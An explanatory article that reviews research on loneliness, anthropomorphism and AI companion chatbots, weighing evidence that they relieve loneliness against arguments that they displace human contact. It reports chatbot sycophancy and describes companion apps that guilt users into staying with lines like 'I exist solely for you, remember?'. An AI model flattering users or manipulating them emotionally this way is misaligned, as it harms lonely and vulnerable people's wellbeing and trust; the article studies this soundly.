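# Loneliness, anthropomorphism and reliance on agreeable AI companions

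## What loneliness, anthropomorphism and AI companionship are

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies, such as Replika and Character.AI, sell chatbots for this purpose, but people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini this way. Researchers disagree about how this affects users. Some think it relieves loneliness, some think it worsens it while seeming to relieve it, and others think the effect depends mostly on the user.

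Much of the disagreement about AI companions concerns loneliness, anthropomorphism (the attribution of human traits to things that are not human), and the tendency of current chatbots to agree with their users. Lonely people may be quicker to see a mind in a chatbot, and people may find it easy to rely on a chatbot that agrees with them. How far this is true depends partly on how researchers define and measure loneliness, anthropomorphism and agreeableness.

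### Loneliness

Loneliness is the feeling of having less social connection than one wants, while isolation is having little contact with other people. Either can occur without the other, as with a contented hermit or a lonely person who has a spouse and a busy office. Social disconnection is a broader term for any lack of connection, whether it has lasted for years or an experimenter has induced it for a few minutes.

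The standard questionnaire for loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 statements. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) gave it to people who then spent three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Respondents rate each statement from "I never feel this way" (0) to "I often feel this way" (3), and the researchers add up the ratings for a total between 0 and 60. The statements include "I lack companionship" and "People are around me but not with me". None of them contains the word "lonely", which probably helps with people who would not call themselves lonely.

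Twenty statements are too many for most large surveys. A common short form asks only about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Other surveys ask people directly how lonely they feel. When Meta and Gallup did this in 142 countries in 2023, 24% of people answered "very" or "fairly" lonely, and the rate was highest among those aged 19 to 29, according to Space Daily's *A survey across 142 countries* (2026). A single question is quick to ask, but the result depends on what people take "lonely" to mean and whether they will admit to being lonely.

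The desire to connect differs from loneliness in that it is a present wish for company, support or someone to talk to. Guingrich and Graziano measured it with three statements, such as "I want or need company right now", which people rated from 1 to 5. Someone with close friends can score high after a bad day, while someone who has been lonely for years can score low, because long loneliness may make people distrust others and feel less motivated to approach them. Researchers can therefore find that the desire to connect predicts some behaviour even when loneliness does not.

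### Anthropomorphism

People anthropomorphise cars, pets and storms as well as computers, and psychologists suspect that wanting company is one of the reasons. To measure how far people do it with a chatbot, Guingrich and Graziano averaged 22 ratings that fall into four groups:

- Experience: can the chatbot feel pain, fear, hunger, love, anger or pleasure?
- Agency: can it plan, remember, exercise self-control, and act morally or immorally?
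- Consciousness: is it conscious of itself, of the user and of the world around it, and does it understand that the user is conscious?
- Human likeness: where does it fall on sliding scales such as fake to natural, machinelike to humanlike, or dead to alive?

A user can reasonably agree that a chatbot remembers things and rate it "responsive" rather than "apathetic", and so get a middling score on this scale, without believing that it is conscious. Guingrich and Graziano also asked people who had played the word games the same questions about the games, and some players attributed mental states to the games. The scale is more useful for comparing people than for finding out what any one person believes.

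### Who uses AI companions

Gallagher (2025), in *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction*, defines AI companions narrowly, as platforms designed for companionship and social relationships. A broader definition includes any chatbot that someone turns to for company or support. The broader definition fits people's behaviour better, because many of them never went looking for a companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, give the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague. They estimate that emotional support makes up roughly 3% of all interactions with general assistants, which number in the billions.

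In Britain, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 adults, a sample representative of the census, before a month-long trial of chatbot conversations. A third of them (33%) said that at some point in the previous twelve months they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support. Far fewer did so regularly: 8% weekly and 4% daily. General assistants dominated, at 68% against 5% for purpose-built companions. (Since 68% is more than 33%, those two shares must have a different base from the headline figure.)

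Estimates of how many American adults use AI for companionship run from 4% to 27%, and most of that spread comes from the wording. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Three months later, researchers at Elon University classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users" in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). But their definition covers seven uses, including amusing oneself, which two-thirds of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot for companionship when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's 4%. On a looser measure, 38% of the group, or about 10% of adult internet users, agreed that "I sometimes chat with AI just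 to feel less alone". A fair guess is that between 5% and 10% of American adults use a chatbot for company in a way that relates to loneliness.

The British figure is higher, perhaps because the question covered more kinds of use, and perhaps because people who sign up to talk to a chatbot for a month are more likely than most to have already tried one.

Age makes a large difference. Among Americans under 30, 20% use chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, against 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over, as Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows. For teenagers the results again swing with the question:

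- McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot by autumn 2025. In the same survey, Pew Research Center found that 16% had used one for casual conversation.
- In Ontario, 21% of 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships, according to Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students*. The researchers collected answers between May 2025 and March 2026.
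- Gallup asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports.
- More than half of American middle and high school students use AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, according to The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026).

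Some of the rise down that list may be real growth, since the surveys span about a year. But different definitions of use can change the figure just as much within a single survey. Gallagher's headline figure of one in three, from a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, is the share of teenagers who used AI companions for social interaction and relationships. In slides on the same survey, Michael Robb counts 758 of 1,060 teenagers (72%) as users of AI companions for any purpose.

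The young companion users in Gallup's survey were also lonelier than other respondents. Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to use the chatbot, the chatbot had affected their social lives, or something else had caused both.

### Agreement, warmth and relationship-seeking

People who worry about "agreeable" chatbots often treat three different behaviours as one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the user's views, actions or self-image whether or not that is warranted. Warmth is a friendly, caring tone. Relationship-seeking behaviour is when a model acts as if it had a personality, feelings and a personal interest in the user.

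Suppose a user skipped a friend's birthday dinner because the friend had forgotten the user's birthday, and asks a chatbot whether that was fair. A sycophantic reply without warmth might read: "Yes, that was fair. She forgot your birthday, so you had no obligation to go to her dinner." A warm reply doesn't have to agree: "Ouch, that must have stung. She was probably hurt too, though, and she may have no idea why you stayed away." A relationship-seeking reply could be: "I was wondering how your week went. I hate being forgotten too. I'd have gone to the dinner, but will you tell me tomorrow what she says?" In this last reply, the chatbot presents itself as having feelings and a personal interest in the user's life, but it does not take the user's side.

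Experimenters have to vary sycophancy, warmth and relationship-seeking separately to learn which of them matters. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, treat sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. They compared a chatbot that affirmed with a neutral one that offered several perspectives, and gave both the same instructions on tone so that a difference in warmth would not explain the results. Kirk and colleagues instead varied relationship-seeking, which in their study includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and the average rose by almost a point a year.

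Ordinary products mix all three, which makes users' reports hard to interpret. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, but the same people may well have liked its tone.

### The suspected chain

The worry about lonely users and agreeable chatbots is really a chain of separate claims, each of which could fail:

1. A disconnected person sees more of a mind in a chatbot than a well-connected person does. This could fail if loneliness makes people withdraw from chatbots as well as from other people.
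2. Because the chatbot seems to have a mind, and because it agrees, the person feels understood. Agreement might be enough for this without any mind in the picture.
3. Feeling understood brings the person back, and they come to rely on the chatbot. Reliance here means only turning to an AI for support or advice, which may be harmless. It becomes dependence when the wish for the AI's company continues or grows although that company brings less enjoyment, no benefit or actual harm.
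4. Time or needs that would have gone to other people go to the AI, which is called displacement. Shi and colleagues argue that one good experience of AI support makes people likelier to choose AI the next time and less likely to choose a person. But the chatbot might instead replace another social surrogate, meaning a non-human or one-sided substitute for company, such as a favourite television character.
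5. With less human contact the person becomes more disconnected, and the process starts again.

Kirk and colleagues warn of "self-reinforcing cycles of demand" from AI that developers optimise for immediate appeal. It is possible to be concerned about part of this cycle without accepting all of it. For example, someone could become dependent on a chatbot and still see their friends as often as before.

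### How to read the statistics

Studies of these links use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. In a hypothetical study, UCLA loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, and after a month a group with a chatbot averages 27 while a group without one averages 30. Dividing the 3-point difference by 12 gives a standardised effect, d, of 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a random member of the chatbot group would be less lonely than a random member of the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

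A standardised β describes an association in standard deviations. If the β between chatbot use and loneliness is 0.10, people whose use is one standard deviation higher score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on loneliness, or 1.2 points in the imaginary example. Researchers have usually adjusted β for other variables, such as age. Unless they assigned the amount of use at random, we cannot tell from β which of the two causes the other.

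A mediator is a variable through which one thing is thought to affect another. Guingrich and Graziano tested whether anthropomorphism links the desire to connect with how much people felt Replika had affected their relationships, for better or worse. A one-unit increase in desire to connect went with a 0.54-unit increase in anthropomorphism, and a one-unit increase in anthropomorphism went with a 0.30-unit increase in felt impact. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16. The direct effect, which does not pass through anthropomorphism, was 0.13, so the mediator accounts for a little over half of the total effect of 0.29. That share is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.03 to 0.33. The study also did not randomly assign participants to see more or less of a mind in Replika. People who are already fond of AI might both attribute a mind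 to the chatbot and credit it with effects on their lives.

A moderator changes how strong an effect is. If sycophancy increased reliance more in lonely people than in others, loneliness would be a moderator.

Because the strengths of the links multiply, the suspected chain could make hardly any difference to the average user even if every link were real. If each of its five links had a standardised strength of 0.3, which is respectable for psychology, the effect from one end to the other would be 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.002. Going round the loop again would add almost nothing. The chain would matter more if there were shortcuts, for instance if agreement led straight to reliance whether or not the user saw a mind in the AI, or if every link were strong in the same small group of people.

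## The case that AI companions relieve loneliness

Someone can feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot without depending on it or seeing less of their friends. Defenders of AI companions think this happens often, and that it matters because many people have nobody to talk to. *4.5 Pct in Japan Constantly Feel Lonely* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports on a Japanese government survey from December 2025, in which 4.5% of respondents said they felt lonely often or constantly and another 13.7% said they sometimes did. Loneliness tended to be stronger among people who seldom ate with anyone else. In 2020, 38% of Japanese households consisted of one person, and The Japan Times cites a projection of 44% by 2050.

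Even people with good friends can't easily call them at three in the morning, and may not want to bring up the same problem for the tenth time. A chatbot is available at any hour, and many users say they don't fear its judgement. Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020), in *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, collected 4,434 reviews of Replika and analysed the 1,854 that mentioned social support. Of these, 77% mentioned companionship and 45% emotional support. One reviewer recommended Replika for "when you're feeling lonely and all your friends are busy". Reviews picked for mentioning support are bound to be favourable, though. When Ta and colleagues asked 66 users, about a third said that Replika had made no difference to them or that they weren't sure.

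### Feeling heard

Psychologists use "feeling heard" to mean the sense that someone has understood your thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. People can get this feeling from someone who isn't a close friend. In one programme, trained callers phoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and after four weeks the people they called were less lonely. Defenders of AI companions argue that if feeling heard is what helps, it should help whether the listener is a friend, a stranger on the phone or a language model.

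Until 2024, the evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness came mostly from users' own accounts. Maples and colleagues, for example, surveyed students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than the average student and felt strongly supported by the app. Three percent said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves, a figure that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) still repeats. The survey can't show how the same students would have felt without Replika, and students who got nothing out of the app had probably stopped using it before the survey. The language models of the time were also far weaker than today's.

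### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues set out to replace such surveys with experiments. Replika's chief executive and investors had told them that lonely people used the app and felt better as a result. The working paper contained six studies. The Journal of Consumer Research published a revised version with five studies under the same title in 2026.

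De Freitas and colleagues began with app reviews. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of 14,440 Replika reviews but only 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Replika reviews that mentioned it averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the rest. The researchers point out that lonely people may simply give higher ratings.

In the first experiment, people recruited online spent 15 minutes in one of five ways. One group talked to a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3, and another talked to a fellow participant. A third group talked to the same chatbot after the researchers told them it was a person, and the analysis kept only the 37% who believed this. The fourth group watched YouTube, and the fifth sat alone with no device. Everyone completed a three-item UCLA loneliness scale, scored from 0 to 100, before and after.

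| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

People who knew they were talking to a chatbot still felt less lonely afterwards, as the "feeling heard" theory predicts. The standardised effect was small, at 0.25.

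De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness "on par" with a person, but the groups were too small to establish that. Based on the reported averages and test statistics, the difference between the person and the chatbot was 0.4 points, with a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way. Talking to a person might therefore be twice as effective as talking to the chatbot, or hardly effective at all. The chatbot did 3.7 points better than YouTube, with a margin of about 5, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the chatbot was better. Half of the 601 recruits also failed a comprehension check, although the results were similar when they were included.

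Later experiments strengthened the evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness. In one, De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking beforehand had primed people to report an improvement. The 713 participants talked either to the companion or to a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Average loneliness was 25.6 in the companion group and 36.9 in the control group, an effect size of 0.40. The published version adds comparisons with journaling, in which people disclose their feelings but get no answer, and with watching YouTube as a distraction. The companion reduced loneliness more than either, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of a seminar by De Freitas.

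Sasin also reports that the loneliest people benefited most. This is encouraging because most participants were online survey-takers, not people who had sought help for loneliness. However, some of the improvement could be regression to the mean, because people who score unusually high on a scale tend to score lower the next time, whatever they do in between.

### The week-long study

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the relief would persist with repeated use by randomly assigning people either to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day or just to report their loneliness once a day. This chatbot ran on GPT-4 and kept notes on earlier conversations. After seven days, 314 people remained in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group.

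On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it, an effect size of 0.20. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that, so if users got bored of the chatbot during the week, it wasn't enough to stop it from working. After their conversations, people in the chatbot group were less lonely than the control group on all seven days, and the difference was clear on four of them.

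But the gap between the groups did not widen. The chatbot group's average before a conversation was also no better than the control group's score in the middle of the week (35.0 on the third day, for instance). Each conversation seems to have brought some relief that mostly wore off by the next day. The abstract's wording changed accordingly, from "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week" in the working paper to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use" in the published version.

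De Freitas and colleagues also asked people to predict how much a chatbot would help. In the 15-minute experiment, people ended up less lonely than they had expected. In the later, week-long study, a separate group predicted an average drop of 4.4 points per conversation, and the actual drop was 5.9. This misjudgement was small, perhaps because ChatGPT had become familiar by then. If people generally underestimate chatbots, some who would benefit may never try one.

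### Does feeling heard explain the relief?

In the test of the mechanism, 1,381 people each talked to one of three chatbots, which all ran on GPT-4 but had different instructions. The companion, "Jessie", was caring and friendly. The second was a general assistant that helped with any topic but was formal and unemotional, and the third was the limited grammar-and-arithmetic bot. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited bot.

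Participants also rated how heard they felt, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 71 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited bot. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for 6.1 of the 6.6 points by which the companion outdid the assistant. How competent the chatbot seemed, for example at keeping track of the conversation, accounted for much less.

The result is good evidence that a chatbot's manner matters, because the researchers assigned it at random. The evidence that feeling heard reduced loneliness is weaker. People rated both in the same questionnaire just after the conversation, and anyone who had enjoyed it might have given better answers to both. The companion also differed from the assistant in several ways at once. For instance, it had a human name, and its users saw "Jessie is writing" where the assistant's users saw a notice that the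 system was processing their request.

The experiment also did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with people. Jessie's effect could come from warmth, affirmation or a mixture of the two, and these might have quite different consequences over time. It is unclear whether people can feel heard by a chatbot without attributing some kind of mind to it. One of the three statements that measured feeling heard was "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", which is hard to agree with while thinking of the chatbot as only a text generator. So relief and anthropomorphism may be harder to separate than the slogan "it doesn't matter who listens" suggests.

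### Older people

Older people are an obvious group to help, since many live alone and have lost partners and friends. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of ten studies in which older people without dementia used talking robots, voice assistants, chatbots or on-screen characters. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52), and no study found that it rose.

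The four robot studies had a larger average effect (0.48) than the six studies of agents without a body (0.27). Satake and colleagues suggest that gaze and movement make a robot seem more like a person and therefore better company. Some users of Hyodol, a doll-shaped Korean robot, called it a grandchild. In a study of voice assistants, lonelier people were more likely to greet the device as they would a person, and those who did became less lonely later. This fits the idea that anthropomorphism helps, but robots may have no advantage, because the interval for their effect runs from 0.02 to 0.94 and so includes the average for agents without a body.

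A bigger problem is that all of these figures compare the same people before and after, without a control group, which can be misleading. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the control group only filled in a short questionnaire, yet became less lonely by about 1.4 points a day. Over the week, that is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, about the same as the average effect of the agents without a body. Most of the older-adult studies were also small, with a median of 18 people using the agent, and none of the ten used a large language model. They show that many older people are willing to talk to machines and don't seem to get lonelier from it, but how much the machines help is still unknown.

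### Surveys in Japan and China

In a much larger survey, Atsushi Nakagomi and colleagues compared 14,721 Japanese adults, 291 of whom already used companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and the Japanese app Cotomo. Chiba University's *対話型「AIコンパニオン」の利用が主観的ウェルビーイングを高める可能性* (2026) reports that, on scales from 0 to 10, companion users scored between 0.2 and 0.3 points higher on life satisfaction and happiness than people who used no AI, and just under half a point higher on purpose in life. People who used AI only for tasks such as searching and summarising showed no clear difference from non-users.

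The association between companion use and well-being was strongest among lonely people, as defenders would expect. It was also stronger among people with a moderate number of friends than among those with very few or very many, which fits the defenders' argument less well. If companions mainly helped people who have nobody, the association should have been strongest among those with the fewest friends. Perhaps companions work better as a supplement for people whose friendships leave something missing. With only 291 companion users, though, comparisons between subgroups are shaky.

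*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, on the other hand, reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't. The association was strongest among people with the least human connection. Among these AI users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. Both surveys took place at a single point in time, so the causation could run the other way. Happier people may be more inclined to try a companion app, and lonelier people more inclined to become dependent on one.

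### Relief that wears off

The main objection is that feeling better after a conversation does not mean being less lonely in general. A chatbot does not introduce its users to anyone, so they may lack human company as much as before. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues lasted at most a week, and longer trials, such as the two-week trial described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, have found no lasting relief. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) states that companions can ease momentary loneliness, but that the benefits are limited and can reverse depending on the user.

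Defenders can reply that a phone call from a friend is worth making even though nobody expects one call to cure loneliness. They also argue that critics are wrong to compare chatbots with good friends, because for someone who is housebound, or awake at night in a remote village, the realistic alternative is often no company at all. Making a bad hour better is a real benefit even if the next evening is just as bad.

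The strength of this reply depends on what "no company" means. In the 15-minute experiment, the chatbot looks very good compared with doing nothing, which left people almost 5 points lonelier. But those people had to sit without a phone, a book or a pet, and few people spend their evenings like that. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people what technology they used to cope with loneliness, the most popular answers were social media and YouTube. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube was smaller, though the later experiment suggests that it is real.

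The reply also assumes that the chatbot has not contributed to the lack of company. That is plausible for a widower who has just started using one, but less so for someone who has turned down invitations in order to talk to a companion every evening for a year. It is also less plausible for users of apps that pressure people to stay when they say goodbye, which De Freitas found in a separate audit that some companion apps do.

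## The case that AI companions feed the need they seem to meet

Critics of AI companions can accept that talking to a chatbot makes people feel less lonely. They worry that this relief leaves people without company and with less reason to seek it, because the discomfort of loneliness prompts people to ring a friend or go to a party.

### Loneliness as a kind of hunger

The neuroscientist John Cacioppo, a pioneer of loneliness research, described loneliness as a biological signal like hunger, thirst or pain. Isolation was dangerous for our ancestors, so finding it unpleasant helped protect them. Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, adds that loneliness makes people try harder with the friends they already have. Someone whose monologues visibly bore their friends feels hurt and talks about something else next time. With an AI companion that always seems captivated,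 they never feel that hurt and so never learn to change the subject.

A chatbot's user still lacks much of what friends provide, such as a lift to the hospital, and now has less reason to seek out friends. If this is right, a companion that relieves loneliness very well could do more harm than a mediocre one, and the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured would not show that companions are good for their users.

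Bloom co-wrote a paper called "In Praise of Empathic A.I." He thinks companions should be available to people who can't act on the signal of loneliness, especially some who are very old or cognitively impaired, because for them it is just needless suffering. He worries mainly about the young.

In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova, Wang and colleagues (2020) had 40 sociable young adults spend ten hours alone, without email, social media or fiction. On another day, the same people went ten hours without food. After the isolation, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than before. They also craved company, though less than they craved food after fasting (66 against 80 on a 100-point scale). *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* likewise reports that going without food had almost twice as large an effect on hunger as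 isolation had on loneliness.

Tomova and colleagues also scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures of their favourite foods and social activities. A part of the midbrain that responds to rewards reacted more to the social pictures after isolation than after fasting. This difference appeared only when the researchers located the region by its response to rewards, not when they used its anatomical outline, so the scans are weaker evidence than the questionnaires.

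People who were lonelier to begin with craved company less after their day alone, and their midbrains responded less to the social pictures. This fits the withdrawal that long loneliness can cause, which *Away from the herd* links to other people starting to seem threatening. The urge to seek company may therefore be strong in a student who has just moved to a new city and weak in someone who has been lonely for ten years. A companion can't remove an urge that has already gone, so the critics' hunger argument applies best to people who have become lonely recently.

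### Surrogates and snacks

Lonely people may also look for a substitute for company, and did so long before chatbots. Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009), in *Social surrogacy*, studied favourite television programmes. In their first study, a survey of 701 students at the University at Buffalo, people said they turned to these programmes when lonely and felt less lonely while watching. In an experiment, the researchers aroused people's need to belong and then asked them to describe a programme. People lingered over the description only if the programme was a favourite. OnFiction (2009) reports that in another experiment, people who thought about a favourite programme had fewer thoughts of exclusion afterwards than people who thought about watching television in general.

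*Chicken soup really is good for the soul* (Troisi and Gabriel, 2011) lists other surrogates, including celebrities and photographs of loved ones, and argues that comfort food can be one too. Few people would call any of these a social problem. Stanford researcher Yutong Zhang compares AI companions to a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). A snack before dinner does no harm, but a person who lives on snacks can be full and still malnourished. Psychologist Elizabeth Dunn similarly compares chatbots to potato chips in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She thinks a starving person should eat the chips, and a lonely person with no better option can reasonably talk to a chatbot, as long as it doesn't replace people.

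Both comparisons hold only if chatbots lack something people need. That is plausible, but researchers don't know exactly what is missing. After the isolation experiment, Tomova and colleagues said a vital next question was how much contact, and what kind, is enough to stop the craving, according to NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses to Social Isolation*.

### Displacement

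Talking to a chatbot takes time that could be spent with friends, and it may satisfy a person's desire for conversation enough that they don't want to see those friends. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, asked 1,131 users of Character.AI how its chatbots had affected their lives. Some answers in the study's supplement describe chatbots displacing human contact. One user wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore". Another felt more introverted because the chatbot had "taken care of some of my need to communicate with real people".

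The researchers had asked specifically for negative effects, so these answers don't tell us how common displacement is. Other users reported no harm or thought the chatbots had improved their social skills. Time with a chatbot may also replace something other than time with friends. Several users complained of lost sleep, and one had stayed up role-playing until 2am, when few friends would have been available.

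Displacement could also affect people who never use a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), by the same team, points out that when someone gives an AI companion the attention they used to give family and friends, the family and friends lose company too. Television can also take attention away from other people, but it can't ask about your day, so a chatbot can probably replace more of what a friend does.

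People were talking less before today's chatbots existed. Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague estimated from recordings of more than 2,000 people that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, or 28% in total, according to the Association for Psychological Science. So critics can't assume AI is to blame if people see less of each other than they used to. But chatbots may do more damage if people have already lost much of their everyday conversation.

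### A companion that never tires

According to attachment theory, people have an inborn system that makes them seek out someone reliable when they are upset. Psychologists first described it in infants, and later in adults' bonds with partners, pets and even objects. Julian De Freitas, whose experiments defenders of AI companions rely on, argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that companions trigger this system unusually strongly.

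Bloom compares AI companions with other things people become attached to. A friend understands and sympathises, but is sometimes asleep or disapproving. A dog is nearly always pleased to see you, but can't follow a story about your boss. Celebrities have inner lives, but don't know that you exist. An AI companion is always available, takes your side, doesn't seem to judge, and appears to understand you and to have feelings of its own. Nothing in our evolutionary past combined all of these, and he thinks we did not evolve to deal with machines that imitate minds this well.

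The limits of human friends may also be useful. Someone who calls the same friend in tears every night will eventually wear her out, and will have to find other support or deal with the underlying problem. An AI companion has no such limit, and one that always agrees won't suggest that the user is part of the problem.

Evidence suggests that attachment to AI companions can be strong. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. But these were active users, who are likely to be the most attached.

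Strong attachment isn't necessarily harmful. In attachment theory, a good attachment figure is also a "secure base", which gives a person the confidence to go out and explore. If companions did this, their users would see more of other people. De Freitas considers the evidence for this tentative but thinks attachment to a companion can be beneficial.

De Freitas also qualifies the idea that companions need nothing from their users. Some apps pressure people to stay by making the companion seem hurt, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" He suggests that this exploits people's wish to look after others, so care that might have gone to a friend or parent goes to the chatbot instead. If so, users who feel guilty about leaving should withdraw more from other people than equally attached users who don't feel guilty. He offers this as a prediction for researchers to test.

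### The Character.AI survey

To find out whether people who use chatbots for company are worse off, Zhang and colleagues surveyed American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. About half had used it for over a year. Participants rated six statements from 1 to 7, including "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely", and the researchers combined the ratings into a well-being score. In addition, 237 people donated chat logs containing 4,664 conversations.

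It is hard to tell who uses a chatbot for companionship, so Zhang and colleagues tried three methods. They asked people their main reason for using chatbots. They had a language model classify people's descriptions of the relationship, looking for words such as "friend" or "partner". They also had language models summarise and classify the donated conversations. People who checked samples of this work mostly agreed with the models' results.

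| Sign of companionship use | How common | Difference in well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of users | −0.48 |
| User's description of the relationship | 51.0% of users | −0.32 |
| Share of donated conversations | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 |

By all three methods, companionship use was associated with lower well-being among people who used chatbots equally intensively. The chat-log figure is the difference for a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of companionship conversations. The differences appear to be in points on the 1-to-7 scale. Judging by the spread of the answers, 0.48 points is a little over a third of a standard deviation.

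In models that adjusted for how many people users could confide in, but not for how intensively they used chatbots, the differences based on users' own answers shrank to 0.22 and 0.14 points. The difference based on chat logs remained 0.27. But the logs are hard to interpret because much of what people do on Character.AI is fiction. One of the supplement's examples of "emotional and social support" is a user seeking the strength to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy plot than a real request for support.

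Overall, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. The intensity scale includes statements such as "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", so it may partly measure enthusiasm. Among people whose main reason for using chatbots was companionship, the association disappeared, so the survey doesn't show that heavier users in this group were worse off than lighter ones.

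### People with few confidants

Participants also said how many relatives and friends they felt able to talk to about private matters. Those with fewer were more comfortable confiding in chatbots and somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using them. They also had much lower well-being, and using chatbots for companionship did not detectably narrow or widen the gap. This counts against the hope that a chatbot can make up for a lack of friends, but also against the idea that companions are especially bad for isolated people.

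Across all kinds of use in the study, more intense use went with higher well-being, and the association was stronger for people with few confidants. These figures seem to contradict Stanford HAI's article about the study, which states that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks. Zhang and colleagues emphasise another side of the same result, that having many confidants made less difference to heavy users' well-being. They suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship, but it is also possible that chatbots most help people with few friends.

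### Confiding in something that can't confide back

If you tell a friend that your marriage is in trouble, you risk her judging you or gossiping. She may tell you about her own bad year in return, so that each of you has trusted the other with something private, and she may ring the next week to ask how you are. Confiding like this usually deepens a relationship between people, and people who do it tend to be better off. A chatbot has no private life to share, although some make up details of one. Pfeifer adds that an agreeable chatbot removes much of the vulnerability and risk of a real conversation.

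Zhang and colleagues found that among people who mainly wanted companionship from a chatbot, those who were one standard deviation more willing to confide in it scored about 0.3 points lower on well-being. Among other users, those more willing to confide scored slightly higher. Critics consider the first result important because they would expect people who confide more in a friend to have higher well-being. To them, it suggests that a relationship with a chatbot can feel like friendship without providing the same benefits.

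But the result rests on only about 130 people, and it did not clearly appear when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions. The researchers also asked how comfortable people felt confiding in a chatbot, not how much they confided.

The main objection is that unhappy people may confide more in chatbots. Someone who is thinking about suicide has more to confide than most people, and would score lower on well-being whatever the chatbot did. The donated chats fit this explanation. Emotional distress came up in 60.8% of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%.

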